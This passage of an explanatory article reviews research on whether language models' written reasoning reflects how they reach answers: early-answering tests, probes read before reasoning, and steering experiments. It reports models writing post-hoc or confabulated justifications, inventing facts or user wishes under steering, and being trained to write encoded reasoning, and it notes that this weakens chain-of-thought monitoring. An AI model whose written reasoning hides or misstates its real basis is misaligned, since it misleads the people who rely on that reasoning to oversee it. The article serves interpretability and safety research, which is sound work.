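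This extra reasoning could affect the answer. Koh and colleagues made R1-Distill-14B pay more attention to the inserted marker, which usually stopped it from reasoning further. On the problems where it had previously continued, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on one maths benchmark and from 84.1% to 68.2% on school maths. Accuracy didn't change on two small sets of competition problems.

If researchers insert the marker and look only at the final answer, they may credit the shortened reasoning with an answer the model worked out afterwards, which would make the commitment point appear too early. Prompts that leave room only for the answer largely avoid this problem. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) instead excludes replies in which the model resumes reasoning before answering. This avoids treating a newly calculated answer as one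 the model already had, but it also removes cases in which the model wasn't ready to answer.

### Two ways to reach the same answer

Suppose a model can recall that 17 × 6 = 102, but in this run it writes 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 60 + 42 = 102, and copies the total from the text in its last forward pass. The written steps produced the answer in this run. But if researchers cut the steps off at any point and make the model answer immediately, it still gives 102, because it can recall the product from memory.

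A model that wrote the same steps and ignored them would give the same results. Researchers can separate some of these cases by changing the text, for example by replacing the written total with 108:

| What the model does in the original run | Answer with the steps removed | Answer with the total changed to 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the total from its steps | 102 | 108 |
| Ignores its steps and answers from memory | 102 | 102 |
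| Copies the total after checking it against memory | 102 | 102 |

If the answer changes to 108, the model can use the written total. If it stays at 102, the model may have ignored the steps, or it may have used them in the original run and rejected the altered version. To tell which happened, researchers would need to examine the internal states that produced the original answer.

In the CASE experiments described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all its answers when dots replaced its reasoning, but changed nearly all of them when the reasoning supported another option. A test that only removed text would have suggested that the reasoning hardly mattered.

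In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a piece of reasoning affect the answer. They acknowledge that their methods don't resolve cases where several parts of the text would each be enough to produce a result.

For some purposes, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, it is enough to know that the model didn't need the text. If a model can answer without writing its reasons, a monitor can't count on the real ones appearing there, even though the model may have used the text.

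### Easy questions and strong prior beliefs

Reasoning can't change many answers if a model is usually right both with and without it. Whenever both answers are correct, they are also the same, so

share of answers unchanged ≥ accuracy without reasoning + accuracy with reasoning − 1

In Lanham and colleagues' early-answering experiments, the model got 96% of the easier science questions right both with and without its written reasoning. At least 92% of its answers therefore had to stay the same, even if the model used every step it wrote. On the algebra problems, accuracy was 28% without the reasoning and 43% with it. These add up to less than 100%, so they don't guarantee that any answers stayed the same.

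Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested this connection on three families of open models. They began with Lanham and colleagues' simpler measure, the share of answers that stay the same with and without reasoning. This had almost no relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025). One reason was that weak models often chose the same letter regardless of the question, which made their answers look stable. The researchers corrected for this as follows:

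Corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling the options

After the correction, the score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues reject the conclusion that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning. They suggest that the weights of more capable models may contain the information in the written steps, and that these models can use it without writing it down.

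Part of this correlation may come from the correction itself. A model that always picks A gets 1 / 1 = 1. A capable model that chooses among four options by content keeps the same letter only about 25% of the time after the options are shuffled. If reasoning leaves 90% of its answers unchanged, its corrected score is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. Accurate models therefore tend to get high scores partly because they choose by content. But the limit set by accuracy doesn't depend on this correction.

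An answer may also stay the same because the model already favoured it strongly. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the probabilities a model gives to the options without reasoning as a stand-in for its prior belief. They measured the strength of that belief with normalised entropy. For n options it is

−(1 / log n) · Σ P(option) · log P(option)

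This measure of uncertainty is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives all options equal probability. The main analysis used Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's prior belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options. Wan and colleagues took a majority vote among four other models to determine which answer the reasoning supported. That answer was more often Mistral-7B's original choice when its prior belief was strong.

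The easiness of some questions can't fully explain this pattern, because the model also tended to keep strong beliefs that were wrong. In those cases, the prior belief may well have shaped both the reasoning and the final answer, which is close to what people mean by post-hoc rationalisation. When the model's initial belief is right, a stable answer is much harder to interpret, because sound reasoning would lead to the same answer. The study is also correlational, so something else about the questions could have affected both the beliefs and the reasoning.

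Prior beliefs can matter outside multiple-choice tests. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model had to answer without reasoning. On 67% of test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after free reasoning. Free reasoning did only 1.9 percentage points better overall. This is good evidence that the reasoning added little on average, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning mattered on a particular question where the answer stayed the same.

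### Later text that checks the answer

Some reasoning matters only if it finds a mistake. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, a model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first pursued the answer 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, but later questioned this. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits.

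If the first answer had been right, the same kind of check would have left it unchanged. Suppose a model solves 100 problems, settles on an answer halfway through each one, and then checks it. It finds that 90 are right and corrects the other 10. In the 90 cases, the commitment point comes before the check, so the whole check looks unnecessary. But without checking, the model would have got 10 more problems wrong. Anyone who looks only at the text after the last change is selecting the runs in which the check found nothing to correct.

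Mo and colleagues found many such corrections in reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected 1,500 pieces of reasoning on maths problems and forced the model to give an answer every 64 tokens. In 736 of them, the model at some point repeated a forced answer that it later abandoned, and 84.2% of those ended with the correct answer. On one problem, the model gave 37 as its forced answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

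They also tested a rule that stops a model after 12 matching forced answers, using two models and three benchmarks. In 216 cases, it stopped on an answer that the model would later have abandoned:

| What would have happened without the stop | Cases |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer becomes correct | 155 |
| A wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer | 45 |
| A correct answer becomes wrong | 16 |

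These were 10.6% of all stops. When the rule required 24 or 30 matching answers, the share levelled off at about 7%. So even a long run of matching answers doesn't guarantee that the model has finished working.

Forced answers can also miss the effect of a sentence that expresses doubt, because the doubt may not change the answer until later. Bogdan and colleagues measured how individual sentences affected the final answer in 20 pieces of reasoning about hard maths problems. They had a model continue 100 times with each sentence and 100 times without it, then compared the final answers in cases where a sentence with a different meaning took its place. Planning and expressions of uncertainty had the most influence by this measure, whereas calculations had the most when influence was measured with forced answers.

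Still, not every later sentence is a useful check. A model can write "let me verify" and then repeat itself, whether or not its answer was right. One way to test a check is to insert a wrong result just before it and see whether the model corrects the error. If it never does, the check probably isn't working.

### Models trained to justify an answer they already have

These tests are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows which of the models' reasoning is post-hoc. For *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore trained versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think to reason in known ways. They used three tasks, including counting business days and finding the largest connected region in a grid. An ordinary model, Qwen3-4B, scored under 20% on these tasks without reasoning and over 90% with it.

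To produce post-hoc reasoning, the researchers put the correct answer in each prompt and trained the model to write ordinary reasoning for it. They trained two other versions, one to write irrelevant reasoning and one to write reasoning in code. Then they measured how the probability of the answer changed when they removed the reasoning, paraphrased it, or replaced it with reasoning about another task.

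| What the model learned to do | Measure that detected it |
|---|---|
| Justify an answer given in the prompt | Necessity (reasoning removed) |
| Write reasoning about an unrelated task | Substantivity (reasoning replaced) |
| Write numbers and key terms in a code | Paraphrasability (reasoning paraphrased) |

Necessity is the closest of the three to early answering, since it amounts to a cut before the first sentence. If p is the probability of the answer with reasoning and p₀ is the probability without it, then

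Necessity = (ln p − ln p₀) / −(ln p + ln p₀)

A necessity score near 0 means the model didn't need the reasoning. During training, the post-hoc model's score fell below its starting point on all three tasks. Liu and colleagues didn't predict how post-hoc reasoning would affect the other two measures, so necessity was the only measure with a clear prediction to test.

The formula can overstate the effect of the reasoning when the model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05, the score is 0.97. If it lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is still 0.82, although the reasoning made almost no practical difference.

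This case was also easy to detect because Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, so the model could copy it. In ordinary post-hoc reasoning, the answer would be in the model's internal states, and a forcing phrase might fail to get the model to state it. Liu and colleagues also assume that the reasoning can't have contributed to an answer that was already in the prompt, but the model could still have copied its final answer from the end of its reasoning. The multiplication example has the same problem.

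In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) got less encouraging results by changing the facts that models relied on. One question asked the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". A model can answer "France" because Paris is its capital or because Paris is a city there. They gave one version of the model a different capital for France, so it could answer "France" only because Paris is a city there. A good test should then score an explanation that calls Paris a city in France higher than one that calls it the capital.

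They ran seven tests on four tasks of this kind, including early answering and added mistakes, and every test often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests with a continuous score did better than those with a yes-or-no result, perhaps partly because yes-or-no tests produce many ties between the two explanations, and a tie counts as a failure. The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves, so a model may have treated them differently from its own reasoning.

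Human judgements provide another check, though they are not known to be correct. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with people's labels of unfaithful reasoning. Predicting that reasoning was unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong did at least as well as every purpose-built measure, with a score of 0.696, where 0.5 is chance. The purpose-built measures scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on correct answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, where people had found most of the unfaithful reasoning.

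### What cutting the reasoning short can establish

A change in the forced answer is more informative than stability. If the answer changes when researchers restore a step, and repeated trials rule out chance, that step affected what the model would answer at that point. Researchers still need to test whether the step's meaning mattered, for example by paraphrasing it or replacing it with unrelated text of the same length.

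If the answer stays the same, the model could give it without the later text, at least in response to that forcing phrase. Carlon and colleagues write that such tests measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided". A stable answer also can't show whether the model used the later text in the original run, because all of that text was in the input to the forward pass that produced the final answer.

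To find out whether later text can affect the answer, researchers have to change that text and keep the earlier reasoning intact. Scalena and colleagues kept the reasoning up to the largest jump in confidence and changed the numbers written after it. Some answers changed, so the later text could still affect them.

Cutting the reasoning short is better suited to measuring how much reasoning a model needs. If a model gives the same answers to a set of questions with half of its reasoning, it didn't need the other half to get those answers. Developers can use this to save tokens if they choose the stopping rule in advance and test it on new problems, including ones where the model would have corrected itself.

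## Is the answer settled before the first word of reasoning?

For some kinds of question, researchers can predict a model's final answer almost perfectly from its internal state before it writes any reasoning. They do much worse on questions that take several steps. An accurate prediction shows that the state contains information related to the answer, but the model may not have settled on that answer, and the reasoning can still change it.

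### Building a probe from two averages

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain one, such as a man using an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima?
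- Logical deduction: does a conclusion follow from facts about the order of three things?
- Sports: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?
- Social judgement: is an action appropriate?

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the reasoning. The researchers built their probe there:

1. The model reasoned about 500 training questions and answered them. For each one, the researchers saved the residual stream vector x at the colon.
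2. They averaged the vectors for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

   w = mean of x before "yes" − mean of x before "no"

3. They scored each of 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between its vector and w:

   s = x · w / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

A higher score means the state points more towards "yes". The probe predicts the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

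The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.3 and 0.1, and two "no" questions score 0.2 and −0.1. The "yes" question has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

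Cox and colleagues repeated this at every layer and reported the result from the best one, a choice that slightly favours the probe. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. For the five models, the table gives the range of AUCs and the average accuracies.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
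| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction questions, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answers to these questions while they write.

Comparing models on that task shows the opposite pattern. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, and had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. One possible reason is that a weak model's final answers are partly random, and no probe can predict a random answer. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the reasoning determined the answer or that the answer was unpredictable.

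### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

The researchers also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with three dots. They then tried a version of the reasoning that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows how many answers changed, as a range across the five models.

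| Task | Reasoning replaced with dots | Reasoning replaced with a wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. The two exceptions were both on sports questions, where it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's.

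On the anachronisms task, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and the models rarely needed their reasoning, but wrong reasoning still changed most answers. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but held "defeasibly", meaning the model can still change it.

The probe was less informative on logical deduction. For Qwen 2.5 3B, its AUC at the colon was only 0.690, yet none of the model's 50 answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning. The model could evidently reach these answers without its own written reasoning. It may have computed them in the few forward passes after the colon, or its state at the colon may have represented them in a way that a single direction can't capture. A low probe AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model needs to reason in writing.

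The dots test left the worked examples in the prompt, including their reasoning. The accuracy test removed that reasoning and also changed the instructions, so it can overstate how much the model's own written reasoning helps. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 75.2% without reasoning and 87.0% with it, but dots changed only 6% of its correct answers, so much of the gain probably came from the prompt.

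### Steering the answer

To find out whether the probe direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the model's states at the layer where the probe worked best:

x′ₜ = xₜ + αw, at every token t after the prompt

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the wrong answer. According to the abstract, this flipped more than half of the answers.

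For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. These also flipped answers, at a rate that levelled off at around 50%, as we would expect if a disrupted model were guessing between two options. The probe direction always worked better than the random vectors. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which were harder to disrupt with a random vector.

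GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning in the flipped cases on whether its premises were true and whether its conclusion followed from them. These are the counts for a random sample of 200:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: 5 | Non-entailment: 40 |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation: 47 | Hallucination: 108 |

In one example of confabulation, a model that had earlier judged "telling on people" inappropriate equated it with whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered that it was appropriate. In an example of non-entailment, a model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that the car was the newest of the three.

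Cox and colleagues focus on confabulation and non-entailment, but more than half of the sampled replies had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. These replies became more common with stronger steering, so the vector probably also damaged the models' general ability to reason. The researchers respond that random vectors had a weaker effect, and that inventing premises to fit a wrong answer takes intact reasoning ability. The second argument is reasonable for the confabulations, but it doesn't cover the larger group of incoherent replies.

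### Did steering change an early decision?

The steering formula leaves the state at the colon unchanged and adds the vector at every later token, including those where the model gives its answer. Steering could therefore work even if the model had made no early decision. A vector that represents "plausible" could make each sentence of the reasoning more favourable and then make "plausible" more likely as the final word.

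Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the final answer directly. They argue that this leaves uncertain where the direction acts, but not what it represents. They calculated the direction only from states before the reasoning, and adding it changed the content of the reasoning as well as the final answer. When they converted the direction into word scores, the top words tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They conclude that a direction relevant to the answer exists before the reasoning and can affect the output, but they take no position on whether steering changes an answer the model had already committed to.

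They also consider whether steering works only by changing the reasoning, which then leads to a different answer. They cite the cases of non-entailment as evidence against this, because the answer changed although the reasoning still supported the old one. But they accept that steering the answer tokens directly would produce the same pattern. We would expect confabulation if the vector acted through the text and non-entailment if it acted on the answer, so neither requires the model's state at the colon to have fixed the answer.

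For future work, they suggest stopping the vector before the final answer phrase, which would separate those two routes. To test the early state, researchers could replace only the state at the colon with one from a question that has the opposite answer, and let the model continue normally. A changed answer would be good evidence that the early state matters, but an unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model can still use the question at later tokens to work out the answer again.

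### A decision or a feature of the question?

A probe may also predict the answer from a property of the question. In the Iwo Jima example, the model's state at the colon could represent a modern object in an old setting, which is nearly all the model needs to answer "yes". Cox and colleagues think the probes detect general concepts like this, such as plausibility, rather than a feature that means "my answer is A". They use "pre-committed answer" more loosely than most readers would expect, to mean any such concept from which an observer could infer the answer.

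*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. These probes can mislead researchers when they compare answers to different questions, because they can succeed just by detecting which questions are hard. Once the baseline included question difficulty, internal states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they still helped to separate two answers to the same question.

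Researchers can't make that second comparison before the reasoning starts, because the same prompt produces essentially the same state at the colon every time. If a model answers "yes" in seven runs out of ten, the answers differ because of the tokens that the software samples afterwards. A probe at the colon can therefore detect how likely the model is to say "yes", but not what it will say in a particular run. Running each question many times would show how many of the questions get answers that vary between runs.

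Even a signal that clearly tracks the model's choice may not control the output. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. A probe could identify the option the model would choose right after the last option in the prompt. When they shuffled the letters, this early signal still tracked the option's content or position. The probe could read the letter only close to the answer.

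They then copied the part of the state that the probe used from one version of a prompt into another version with a different correct letter. This had almost no effect on the answer when they did it at the end of the options, but a large effect at the last token before the answer. The probe could therefore read the winner before that part of the state could control the output.

A different early signal, found in the states at the end of each option and indicating whether that option was correct, did have an effect. When Wong and colleagues moved this signal from one option to another, the score of the corresponding letter shifted toward its value in the original prompt, covering 75% to 87% of the distance in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. They caution against comparing the two experiments too closely, because one changed a single direction in the state and the other changed several.

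*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* links a similar signal to written reasoning. In models from three families, it finds a direction for correctness in the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. Steering with this direction made the models invent reasoning for the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step maths.

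### Deciding whether to call a tool

Many models can call tools, which are functions, such as a weather lookup, that software runs for them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for the decision to call a tool in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, the AUC for detecting this decision was above 0.9 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

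The probe's AUC fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. Up to a fifth of the decisions may therefore have changed during the reasoning, although some mismatches could be probe errors.

These probes may also have read features of the request. In When2Call, the list of available tools can be empty, which by itself makes a call unlikely. The BFCL test combined one set of requests that the tools could handle with another that no tool suited, so a probe could do well by telling the two sets apart. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a related readout at the last prompt token as predicting which tool the request needs, which is as much a fact about the request as about the model's choice.

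Steering adds some causal evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered using the difference between the average states before "tool" and "no tool" decisions. The table shows how often their strongest steering reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 new requests.

| Model | When2Call: stopped a call | When2Call: caused a call | BFCL: stopped a call | BFCL: caused a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
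| Qwen3-4B, with thinking | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with thinking | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. This result is cleaner than that of Cox and colleagues, whose random vectors flipped many answers.

But Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so their experiment can't isolate an early decision either. Steering Qwen also worked better with thinking than without it in all four comparisons. That is hard to explain if the reasoning merely justified a choice the model had already made, because steering should then have worked about as well in both modes. The reasoning written under steering probably contributed to the effect, since it gave the vector more tokens to act on and later tokens could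 build on the changes in earlier ones.

The reasoning often made the new decision look justified. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but Qwen's only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted the same limitation, then decided that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how steering had changed the replies. They agreed on 58 cases where steering had caused Qwen to call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, the main change was that Qwen invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it.

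Steering against a tool call more often produced long, hesitant reasoning. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally called the search tool. Under steering, it wrote almost three times as much reasoning, raised the missing state as a problem, and asked the user for more information. A reader would likely think Qwen didn't search because the user hadn't named a state, but the researchers had caused the change with a steering vector.

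Other work suggests that these choices are generally easy to change. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that steering switched the model to a chosen tool in 56% to 78% of new tool pairs across eight models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) steered only cases where the model's action didn't match the request's needs, because it had called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did. Steering corrected some of these actions, which suggests that the steering direction relates to the action and not just to the request.

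### A wrong answer that reasoning rarely corrects

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B the question about walking or driving to a car wash 100 metres away. Across five prompts, with and without thinking, the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies and driving, the correct answer, in 10. Even with thinking, between 85% and 100% of the answers to each prompt were wrong.

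An earlier run had suggested that thinking helped much more. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the share of wrong answers with thinking ranged from 45% to 95%. Jo read the 35 replies that seemed to contain no recommendation and found that 31 had run out of tokens mid-thought. The scoring had counted them as avoiding the wrong answer. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and reran all the thinking trials, the apparent benefit disappeared.

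The consistently wrong answers could come from an early commitment or from the model making the same mistake each time it reasons. To look for an early commitment, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Given states from immediately before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, compared with 4 of 23 for states from unrelated prompts.

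However, those 22 readings came just before the recommendation, when a thinking model had already written its reasoning. At the start of the reply, the oracle answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 cases where the model went on to recommend walking. With so few cases, the difference from the unrelated prompts could easily be due to chance.

The oracle also answered "walk" in five of the six cases where the model was about to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning sometimes overrides it late. But if the oracle were detecting a settled choice, it should have answered "drive" immediately before the model produced that word. It may instead have picked up a general association between short distances and walking.

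The oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even with states that included the tokens of a recommendation to walk, the oracle identified the recommendation in only 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked what answer the model would give, but in 11 of 16 when Jo asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". Jo calls the results preliminary.

### When an explanation-first reply resembles an answer-first one

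If a model's answer is already settled at the end of the prompt, its explanation comes first in the text but not in the computation. Let h be the internal states at the end of the prompt. The two kinds of reply then have similar structures:

Answer-first: q → a, then q and a → e

Explanation-first, with an early answer: q → h, then h → e and h → a

In both cases, the model can write an explanation that fits an answer it already has. But an early answer in h, which later tokens access through the KV cache, can still change, as the effect of wrong reasoning on anachronism questions shows.

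The resemblance is strongest for social judgements, where the probe was nearly perfect, removing the reasoning changed at most 2% of answers, and even wrong reasoning changed fewer than 40%. It is weak for long sums, where the model can't reach the answer without writing out its totals.

Training may also affect how early the answer is settled. Cox and colleagues found that the probe was much weaker on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B than on the other models for every task except anachronisms. Steering had almost no more effect than random vectors, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the reasoning text. This is plausible, but they tested only one reasoning model, and Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the tool decisions of two others.

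Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning, including an explanation that follows an early answer, can still be faithful. For example, a model that detects the iPhone while reading the Iwo Jima sentence may then correctly name it as the reason for its answer.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues link this ability to better text prediction after pretraining and to some changes in architecture. As models get better at this, more explanations written before the answer may describe answers the models could already have given.
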